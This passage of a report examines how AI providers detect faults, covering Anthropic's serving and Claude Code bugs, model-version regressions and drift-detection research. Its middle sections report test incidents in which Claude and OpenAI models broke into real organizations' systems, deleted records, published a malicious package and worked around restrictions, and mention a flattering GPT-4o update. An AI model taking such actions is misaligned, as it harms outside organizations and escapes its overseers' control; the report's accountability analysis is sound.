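The investigators were looking at three faults at once. On August 25 a misconfiguration had started to corrupt some answers, for example by putting Thai or Chinese characters into English text. A change made at about the same time had exposed an old bug in the compiler that translates the model's code for Google's TPU chips. The bug sometimes produced completely wrong results when the system looked for the most likely next words. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025)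 notes that the problems first looked like normal variation but had three separate causes, and that outside engineers saw how hard it is to run one service on three kinds of hardware.

Of the three bugs, the compiler bug is the hardest to describe in terms of which users were affected first and last. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the set of requests that a chip processes together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Whether a person got a bad answer therefore depended partly on how many other people were sending requests at the same time. A workaround from the previous December had hidden the bug, so it existed before any of the complaints.

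Anthropic's engineers ran benchmarks and safety tests, made spot checks by hand, and sent changes to small canary groups before releasing them more widely, but these checks didn't stop the faults. The benchmarks missed them partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a task after the user has seen it make errors.

Privacy rules also slowed the search. In passages that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explains that its controls limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. Most users presumably want such limits, so I wouldn't call them a flaw, but they mean that the users who submit feedback decide which faults engineers can examine.

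The repair also reached customers in stages. On September 9, in the status notice *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced that it had found and resolved two faults, one of which had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later it added Claude Opus 3 to the notice, and on September 17 it closed the incident. A timeline by the developer news site FAUN.dev shows that the routing fix was complete on Vertex AI on September 16 but not on Bedrock until September 18, a day after the incident was closed. It was sensible to start with the customers who had the most misrouted requests, but anyone on Bedrock who read the notice on September 17 would have thought the problem was over.

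The notice's "small percentage of requests" and the postmortem's "about 30% of Claude Code users" can both accurately describe the same fault, because one counts requests and the other counts users. Customers had only the milder description until the postmortem came out.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months after the misrouting began, Anthropic again had three overlapping faults. These were in the software around the model, so they affected Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. They did not affect the API, so businesses that had built their own products on it had no problems this time, although the 2025 faults had affected them along with everyone else.

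The lower default for reasoning effort lasted the longest of the changes, 34 days from March 4 to April 7. Anthropic had already found in its own tests that the new setting slightly lowered intelligence and made answers much faster, and a message in the product explained the change. The company expected users to prefer the faster answers, but they soon told it that they preferred the higher intelligence.

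The second change introduced a bug that lasted 15 days, from March 26 to April 10. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to it. To make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour, engineers meant to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, the software deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. The bug affected only users who resumed a session after such a break, and their assistant repeated itself and lost track of what it was doing. Anthropic believes the bug also used up subscribers' allowances faster than they expected.

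The word limit in the system prompt lasted only four days, from April 16 to April 20. Engineers found it by deleting the prompt's lines one at a time and running a broader set of tests on each version. They were investigating because users had complained for weeks about other problems. Without those complaints, the limit might have stayed much longer, since it had already passed several weeks of internal testing.

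A drop of 3% is easy to miss. If it means that the model solves 77% of tasks instead of 80%, detecting it with 80% power would take about 2,900 separate tasks per version, based on the formula for comparing two rates. With a test suite of a few hundred tasks, the drop would usually be indistinguishable from chance.

At least one of the changes was in effect on 41 of the 47 days between March 4 and April 20. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, so it introduced two of the three faults during the investigation.

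### Why the staff didn't see it

Employees are supposed to be the first canary group, but they didn't catch the forgetting bug in their everyday use of the product. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test also missed it. One reason is that the bug occurred only in stale sessions, which testers rarely have. Another is that many employees were running a different build of Claude Code, which Anthropic uses to try out new features.

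Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even employees who tested the public build didn't see it. Once engineers began investigating, they needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

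This is a general weakness of testing updates on staff first at a company that runs many experiments. The more features employees are trying out, the less their software resembles the customers' software, so a week without problems inside the company is weaker evidence that customers will have none.

The reports that finally exposed the faults came from users who used the "/feedback" command or posted examples online that others could reproduce. A reproducible example is much more useful than a complaint that Claude seems dumber this week, but few people can produce one because it requires reducing a problem to the steps that cause it.

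The company also ran the faulty code through its automated reviewer again. With Claude Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug, while with Opus 4.6 it didn't. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 six days after fixing the bug. Better models may catch more of these mistakes before release, but one bug that engineers already knew about is weak evidence for that.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. It also promised to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it edits Claude Code's system prompt, and to restrict changes meant for one model to that model. Any change that might trade away intelligence will roll out gradually, with a soak period during which the company holds the change at one stage and waits for problems to surface. Anthropic also reset subscribers' usage limits.

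Using the public build probably would have helped, though the display change hid the bug there too. A soak period depends on the reports that arrive during it. The forgetting bug produced vague complaints for days, and a smaller group of users would have produced fewer of them. A gradual rollout would at least have kept the bug away from most customers in the meantime. There is some reason to be cautious about the promises, because InfoQ reported in 2025 that Anthropic was changing its internal processes to prevent a repeat, and the tests missed the next faults as well.

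### Warnings before a launch

Two older cases at Microsoft went wrong in a different way, because someone had reported the problem before the wider release.

The Windows 10 update of October 2018 is the clearer case. Microsoft released it even though volunteer testers had reported missing files. The people affected had typically redirected a folder such as Documents to a new location but left some files in the old folder, and the update deleted that folder and the files in it. Most Windows users have never redirected a folder, which helps explain why there were few reports. Microsoft paused the update within days, before it reached the much larger number of people waiting to get it automatically. The staged rollout therefore limited the damage, even though the testers' reports had not prevented the release.

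The other case is the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft tested an early version in India, and in November 2022 a user complained on its public support forum that the bot was rude and misbehaving. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, and within about ten days journalists and other early users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted people or declared its love for them. One forum post doesn't show how common the behavior was in the trial, and it would have been easy to overlook among ordinary complaints. But a trial in one country does little for people elsewhere if nobody is responsible for reading what its users write.

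In both cases, someone noticed the problem before the launch but the company acted after it, so the time to detection depends on which event counts as detection.

### Outsiders and models without users

Everyone affected in the cases so far was using the product. In 2026, several unreleased or internal systems harmed organizations that had no connection to them, when there was no user rollout to slow down.

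Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests of the kind the company runs before a release. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a sealed environment and were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

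Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. An internal research model broke into unrelated organizations' accounts but stopped when it recognized that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

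The early Opus 4.6 was a checkpoint saved partway through training, and the research model was not a product. All the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds before public release, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do unrestrained. Anthropic calculates that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a later public model, would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth. The outsiders were therefore exposed to less restricted models than the public would have been, and they had no way of knowing about the test.

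Detection was slow and was prompted largely by another company's incident. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests and stopped running them, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April, and notified the organizations on July 27. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

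That first review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. It missed a batch of runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic found that batch in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In it was the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened seven months earlier, in January. The company then searched about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious.

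The PyPI package would have done more damage if only Anthropic had been monitoring for problems. PyPI's own security system automatically removed the package after about an hour, weeks or months before anyone at Anthropic knew of it.

 Automated checks at the receiving end may protect outsiders better than anything in the developer's release process.

Hugging Face also detected its intruder without help. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it announced that it had found an intrusion and suspected an AI agent, but learned only the following week that the agent was OpenAI's. OpenAI had been running the system with reduced guardrails in what it believed was an isolated environment. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

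Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, found further cases in its own tests. The institute had not told the models to stay off the internet, and its researchers weren't sure when, or how far, the agent understood that its actions were real.

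### The Medicare portal

The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, because the Australian parliament has published almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for Medicare statistics after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed.

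| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
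| September 19 | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

The first 54 days of delay were mostly because OpenAI had not noticed the breach, which it found in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the government. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Government agencies were slow to pass the news upward, but 83 of the 92 days had gone by before they received it.

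The system had no public users. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the access happened "during internal training and evaluation", and Information Age describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that the model was still in training. It also lists three other public bodies whose websites or systems were involved: the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department, and the national health and welfare institute.

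The Australian government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted data. By that account, patients were not harmed, but for 83 days nobody outside OpenAI could check.

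### How long detection took

In the table, "detection" is the date the company responsible recognized a problem or, if that date isn't public, the date it acted on one.

| Case | Group hit | Group spared | Time to detection | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude misrouting, August 2025 | Sonnet 4 users, including about 30% of active Claude Code users | Nearly everyone on Vertex AI and most people on Bedrock | About 3 weeks to an investigation, 30 days to a fix | Users |
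| Claude Code's lower default, March 2026 | Users who kept the default | API customers and users who raised the setting | Complaints soon after, 34 days to a reversal | Users |
| Claude Code's forgetting bug, March 2026 | Users who resumed a session after a long break | API customers and people who worked without long breaks | 15 days to a fix | Users |
| Claude Code's word limit, April 2026 | Users of Claude Code | API customers | 4 days | Anthropic, while investigating complaints |
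| Windows 10 update, October 2018 | About 1 in 10,000 installations | People waiting for the automatic update | Days after release, months after the first reports | Volunteer testers, then users |
| Bing chatbot, 2022–2023 | Trial users, then early public users | People still on the waiting list | More than two months after a trial user's complaint | A trial user, then journalists and the public |
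| Claude test, January 2026 | Outside organizations | Claude's users | About 7 months | Anthropic |
| Claude tests, from April 2026 | Three organizations and the systems that ran the package | Claude's users | Up to 3 months | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI's users | About a week for OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Four Australian public bodies | OpenAI's users | Up to 54 days | OpenAI |

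Faults in products came to light within days or weeks because some of their many users complained. OpenAI took three days to notice the problem with its GPT-4o update, which anyone could recognize as odd from a screenshot. Intrusions into outsiders' systems mostly took months to come to light, because the victims didn't know anything had happened and nobody had read the companies' records of them. The exception was Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff.

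These times probably understate how long faults in general go unnoticed, because a fault that nobody notices never appears in a table like this one. If half of all faults are found after ten days and the other half are never found, a reader of postmortems will conclude that faults take ten days to find.

Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic said in its 2025 postmortem that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail about its systems. Six of the ten rows above come from Anthropic, which may reflect its willingness to publish more than the quality of its software. Publishing can also draw criticism. InfoQ (2026) reports that programmers heatedly discussed the Claude Code postmortem, although some gave the company credit for the detail.

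Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. The industry has no common standard for when a company must disclose such an incident.

A company willing to disclose incidents may still leave out details that outsiders need to check its account. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed further cases in which Claude had, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal, but it withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid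 exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the details readers have to rely on Anthropic's own assessment of the harm.

A company's first account can also be wrong in good faith. In July, Anthropic described its three test incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. Six weeks later it withdrew that judgment, and it now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in a way that let them continue. Anthropic had also found it encouraging in July that the research model stopped by itself. When it reran the model from points in the same record, the model usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck. METR has since agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to the records and employees.

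Anthropic's postmortems break the faults down by model, product and platform, which shows, for example, that Vertex AI customers were nearly unaffected in August 2025. The biggest gap is the lack of a breakdown by subscription plan, country or language, so readers can't tell whether free users got more bad answers than subscribers did. The postmortems also report misrouted requests and how many days the faults lasted, but they don't estimate how much faulty code people shipped or how many hours they lost.

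## Measurements by outside researchers: uneven regressions and fixed versions that change

Postmortems cover only the faults a company has found and decided to describe. Outside researchers can look for others by giving two versions of a model the same questions, or by sending one version the same question for months. They have found that updated models often get questions wrong that earlier versions got right, even as the average score rises, and that a model can change while its name stays the same.

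### Lost answers behind a better average

Suppose a provider gives an old and a new version the same test, and accuracy rises from 80% to 85%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 76% | 4% | 80% |
| Old version wrong | 9% | 11% | 20% |
| Total | 85% | 15% | 100% |

The 4% of answers that got worse are sample-level regressions. They can't be detected from average accuracy, which would also rise from 80% to 85% if no answers had got worse, or if 15% had. In all three cases, the update would win an A/B test that compares average scores.

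A person who asks something different every day gains from this update, because more than twice as many answers improve as get worse. Marta asks the same kind of question every Friday, so if hers is among the 4%, she may get a wrong answer every week until the next update. Companies that build on models face the same problem. If a product depends on ten separate tasks that the old version did correctly, and each has a 5% chance of breaking (4% out of 80%), the chance that at least one breaks is about 40%.

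Researchers use both percentages. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on regressions, divides the number of regressions by the total number of questions, which gives 4% here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of questions the old version answered correctly, which gives 5%.

Sheng and Lu studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The table gives the lowest and highest regression rates among the five updates on each of six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

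| Benchmark | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 29.4% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K (simpler math) | 2.6% | 23.6% |
| MATH (harder math) | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| HumanEval (code) | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| MBPP (code) | 10.1% | 14.0% |

Average accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. The most extreme case is Mistral's update from version 0.2 to 0.3. On MATH, the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved, but its accuracy still rose by 1.8 percentage points because it solved an even larger number that the old one had failed.

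These rates are probably higher than users of a leading commercial model would see. The models are small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and Sheng and Lu didn't let any of them reason at length before answering. Some of the lost answers were also lucky guesses. Accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and if two versions both guess among four options, the second will miss three-quarters of the questions the first got right by luck. A strong model also can't regress as often, because the share of answers that regress can't exceed the new version's error rate.

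Commercial models also regress. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. They used two sets of instructions and kept each the same across versions. With the simpler set, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini turned 28% of all judgments from right to wrong, about half of those the older model had got right. (The paper describes the 28% as a share of the correct judgments, but that doesn't fit its accuracy figures.) With the more elaborate set, the same replacement slightly raised accuracy.

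Smaller updates made fewer judgments worse. Google released Gemini 3.5 through 3.8 Flash between May and September 2026, and the last update, from 3.7 to 3.8, worsened only 2.3% of judgments under the simpler instructions. The larger changes are unlikely to be due to chance, since repeating the whole test on the same Gemini version changed the accuracy score by less than a tenth of a point.

Going back to an older version also causes regressions. The move from Llama 3 to 3.1 caused regressions in 6.7% of judgments, and the move back caused them in 21.8%. A provider that rolls back an update because of one fault therefore also undoes the update's fixes, possibly for users the fault didn't affect.

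### Why regressions are hard to predict

If a provider could predict which answers an update will break, it could send those questions to the old version or to a human reviewer. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs. Some measure a model's uncertainty, such as the probability it assigns to its own answer. Others measure how much the update changed the model, for example by comparing the probabilities the two versions assign to the same text.

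They scored each sign by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen broken answer above a randomly chosen preserved one, so random guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence in the new version scored between 0.82 and 0.85. On HumanEval, it scored 0.42 for the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, which is worse than chance. Comparisons between versions helped more often with code and harder math, but not for every update, and combining several of them rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

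Sheng and Lu suggest an explanation that they haven't tested directly. A multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, so the model's confidence in that decision captures most of the risk. A program depends on hundreds of tokens, and one wrong step can make it fail even if the model had high confidence in every line.

They also looked at a larger jump, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which raised average accuracy by 29 points. In the five ordinary updates, the multiple-choice answers that broke were mostly ones the old model had been unsure about, but from Llama 2 to Llama 3 on MMLU-Pro, they were more often ones it had been confident about. A rule that a company develops on small updates to predict which answers will break may therefore be wrong for a large one.

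The scores above also depend on knowing which of the old answers were right. Without that knowledge, the confidence scores on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. To test the remedy, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. For the Gemma update on HumanEval, this repaired 29% of the regressions and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other cases it repaired a similar share, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly because the old version got other questions wrong.

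Calculating any of these signs requires access to a model's internal calculations or to probabilities that closed models don't fully expose. OpenAI or Google could do this before a rollout, but most of their customers couldn't.

### Who loses: few studies by language or user group

Researchers usually classify regressions by task and rarely study who would have been using the model. The closest evidence on user groups comes from work on instructions, languages and dialects.

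Users who don't state their requirements in the prompt seem to be at greater risk. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined updates among three versions of GPT-4o and among three of Llama 3. Behavior got worse in 22.9% of cases. Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48% less likely than its May version to write answers that are easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for them. A company can add such requirements to its prompt once it knows about them, but someone typing a quick question into an app relies much more on the model's defaults.

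*M-GATE* (2026) tracks translation quality across model releases and finds that low-resource languages, those with little training text, are catching up. Their average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) likewise finds that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered legal questions better than Gemini 1.5 Flash in English and in other languages, although scores remained higher in English than in German. These results count against the idea that updates generally make models worse in smaller languages. But they are averages, and the average for Nepali could rise while some Nepali speakers lose answers they relied on.

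The results are worse for **quantization**, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision to save memory and money. A provider can quantize a model without changing its name. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) found that quality fell more in languages the model already translated poorly. Scores stayed close to the original for French and Japanese and fell most for Zulu and low-resource Indian languages. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), which tested small models, found that quantization lowered English performance by at most 5.4%. After quantization, Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% in both Hindi and Yoruba on a test where guessing gives 10%. However, quantization also harmed some languages that were well represented in the training data.

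*Beyond Perplexity* (2024) reports that compressing models made them worse at predicting both African American English and "standard" English, and did not narrow the existing gap between the two.

These studies show that a company could miss most of the damage from a cheaper way of serving its model if it tests only in English. None of them shows that a large provider has harmed speakers of a particular language by quantizing its main model.

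Bertran, Martinez and colleagues warned in *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) that updates can make a model worse for particular groups, and they tested two remedies on image classifiers. A more recent audit, *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), found that stereotypes in the characters OpenAI's models invent often returned in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 after earlier versions had reduced them. The audit measured how the models portray groups, which may not match how well they serve users from those groups.

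### Does a named model stay the same?

Early evidence that models drift came from a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. It found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study confused changed behavior with lost ability. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those marks as errors. The objection is right about GPT-4's programming skill, but the change would still have broken a customer's product if it ran the output directly.

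This drop comes from a 2023 study that compared openly different versions, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out, but Chishti and colleagues cite it as drift without a version change. Checking whether one version stays the same requires repeated testing, which used to be expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Model Equality Testing, a method that Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin published in 2025, compares samples of a model's answers statistically. Running it every hour for a year on one model would cost about $146 at GPT-4.1's prices.

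Chauvin and colleagues reduced that to 14 cents with log-probability tracking. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 tokens. They repeat this an hour later.

The numbers vary a little even when nobody has changed anything, because the arithmetic depends slightly on which machine handles a request and what else it is processing. The researchers therefore compare averages. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i over 24 hourly readings, bᵢ is its average over the next 24, and n is the number of different tokens seen, the size of the shift is

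S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

They flagged a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that model and provider. A shift of 1.0 means the probability of a typical token rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of further training, but these thresholds are high, so the field study probably missed many smaller changes.

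The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by one provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models.

That last figure partly reflects which endpoints they monitored, since most belonged to companies that host open-weight models. Dividing the number of changes by the time the endpoints were monitored gives a fairer comparison. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about one every four years per endpoint. The other seven providers had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about one every eleven months per endpoint.

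OpenAI's endpoints had no flagged changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 a year. The result doesn't cover ChatGPT, where OpenAI can also change the system prompt and the choice of model.

When a customer rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, the company chooses the software, hardware and precision, so the service can change even though the published weights can't. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 suspected changes therefore remain unconfirmed. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, or a harmful change from an improvement.

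### Detecting changes without seeing probabilities

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the model's ordinary output.

B3IT relies on questions for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. It also uses a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of token. If only two tokens are in contention and the first leads by a score of d, the model picks it with probability

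p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature. Suppose the tokens are exactly tied, so each has a 50% chance, and then a tiny update gives the first a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its chance rises to 50.25%, which would take an enormous number of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 73%. If the first token had led by 1 from the start, the model would pick it practically every time at the low temperature, both before and after the update, and nobody would see a difference. Ties at low temperature therefore make very sensitive detectors.

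To find ties, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep any prompt whose replies vary. They then send up to five of these prompts 50 times each for a baseline, and three times each at every later check. If a prompt that used to get two different replies now always gets the same one, the model has probably changed.

The researchers looked for such prompts on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. The monitoring trial used an earlier, smaller set of 53 endpoints. Over 23 days of daily checks, B3IT identified eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the earlier field study, although the two used different endpoints and thresholds.

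One of the eight has a public explanation. Together AI, a hosting company, recorded in its changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name and received answers from the new model.

Hourly checks would cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year. The monitored endpoints were cheap, and at GPT-4.1's prices the cost would be about $2.20. The method doesn't work when a provider hides the start of the model's output, as Amazon did for two models that reason before answering.

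Two companies can also serve the same model differently. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared hosts of Kimi K2, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. In November 2025, Moonshot's own service was completely stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's service detected a change. In December, after their system had flagged a change at a third host, Parasail, the company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware suppliers. Which host customers of open-weight models choose may therefore matter more than which version they choose.

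### What pinning protects against

Pinning stops announced version changes, which avoids losses for a product with many working prompts. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI, which suggests that a model with a fixed name can stay the same for months.

An alias does not guarantee that the model behind it stays the same. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on one task, predicting the band gap of materials. The typical prediction error shifted by nearly half a unit in a single day, which the paper traces to a change at the endpoint on November 20, 2024. That date is also in the name of a GPT-4o version, so an alias may simply have switched to that version.

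Even a pinned model can behave differently if the provider changes how it serves the model, as Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 showed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found drift in a Claude 4.6 model whose name, according to Anthropic, always refers to the same weights and configuration. One measure of the model's bias halved between test dates, while a related measure stayed exactly the same. The model's use of reasoning also changed. In June it reasoned before answering in 59% of runs. In a later setup meant to recover the June behavior, it reasoned in every run but produced only about 80% as much reasoning in total.

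That is one study of one model, and outside tests of a closed model can't identify the cause. *Silent Updates* (2026) shows that providers could make changes easier to trace. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents and keeps old deployments available. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it serves some models.

Pinning also delays fixes. In the example of the update from 80% to 85%, a pinned customer keeps the 4% of answers that the new version would have broken but misses the 9% that it would have fixed. If one of those fixes closes a security hole in the code the model writes, waiting is riskier than updating. The customer can't take the fixes without the regressions, because both come with the same weights.

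Eventually the provider retires the version and the customer has to move to another. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how open-source applications did this. An estimated 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, when the application had already begun to fail. Projects that were popular or had been through a retirement before did no better than others. In 94% of the applications, programmers had written the model's name directly into the code.

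Longer notice was associated with far fewer late moves. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of moves came too late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by 2.7 cuts the odds of a late move by about three-quarters. By that estimate, reducing notice from six months to 60 days, as Anthropic did with its stated minimum, would make the odds four to five times higher. This is a correlation across different products, so the true effect may be smaller. Commercial firms with paying customers may also react faster than volunteers.

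The work involved varies widely. Applications that only send prompts needed a median of 6 new lines of code, while those with a fine-tuned model, which a customer has trained further on its own data, needed nearly 700. These counts leave out the work of checking whether the new model's answers are still right. Customers who pin a version also tend to skip versions, so they may face the regressions from several updates at once.

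### Testing an update before adopting it

A customer who has pinned a model version can test the replacement before the pinned version is retired. Chishti and colleagues propose that each customer write down what its application requires, group its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and block an update if any group misses its target. For a tool that writes database code, they suggest requiring a pass rate above 95% on the database tests, correctly formatted output every time, and no security violations.

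In the researchers' own trial of 25 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data that a receiving program wouldn't expect. Several models returned an empty result because of security concerns, whereas the older Haiku 3.5 had returned data. Some of these changes may reflect better caution, but a billing system still fails if it receives an empty file.

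In one case, Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, then failed a security test on the same task the next day. Chishti and colleagues take this as a sign of an unannounced change in the infrastructure. The difference could just as easily be chance, since they ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand, through the Claude website. A model that fails a task 20% of the time will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time.

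Reliable results take many more runs. By the rule of three, a customer needs about 60 runs without a failure to be reasonably sure that a task fails less than 5% of the time, or 1,500 runs for 25 prompts. The computing would probably cost a few dollars for short tasks on an inexpensive model. The labor of writing the tests and grading the answers costs more. A program can check whether output is in the right format or whether code runs, but someone who knows the subject has to judge whether advice to a tenant or a patient is still sound.

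A software company with its own engineers can do this, particularly if it already tests its code automatically. A firm with two programmers could manage a few dozen automatic checks on its most important tasks, and could add change detection for a few dollars a year to learn when to run them again. Kim found that most open-source projects moved only after their applications had broken, which suggests that many small teams don't do even this much.

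People who use the apps have almost no way to run such tests. Marta could save last month's schedule with the correct answer and ask the chatbot about it every Friday before she uploads the new one. That would take a minute and might catch a persistent fault in how the model reads her table. But she would have to know that the model can change, and if the test failed, she couldn't go back to an earlier version.

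## When a model is withdrawn or restored: who waits and who loses

A company can return everyone to an earlier version of a model or remove a version that many people like. Either decision helps some users and hurts others, and so does the order in which users are switched. When OpenAI rolled back its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, free users went first and so got rid of the fault sooner. When a company withdraws a model that people rely on, it is better to go last, because those users keep the model longer.

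### GPT-4o's removal and return

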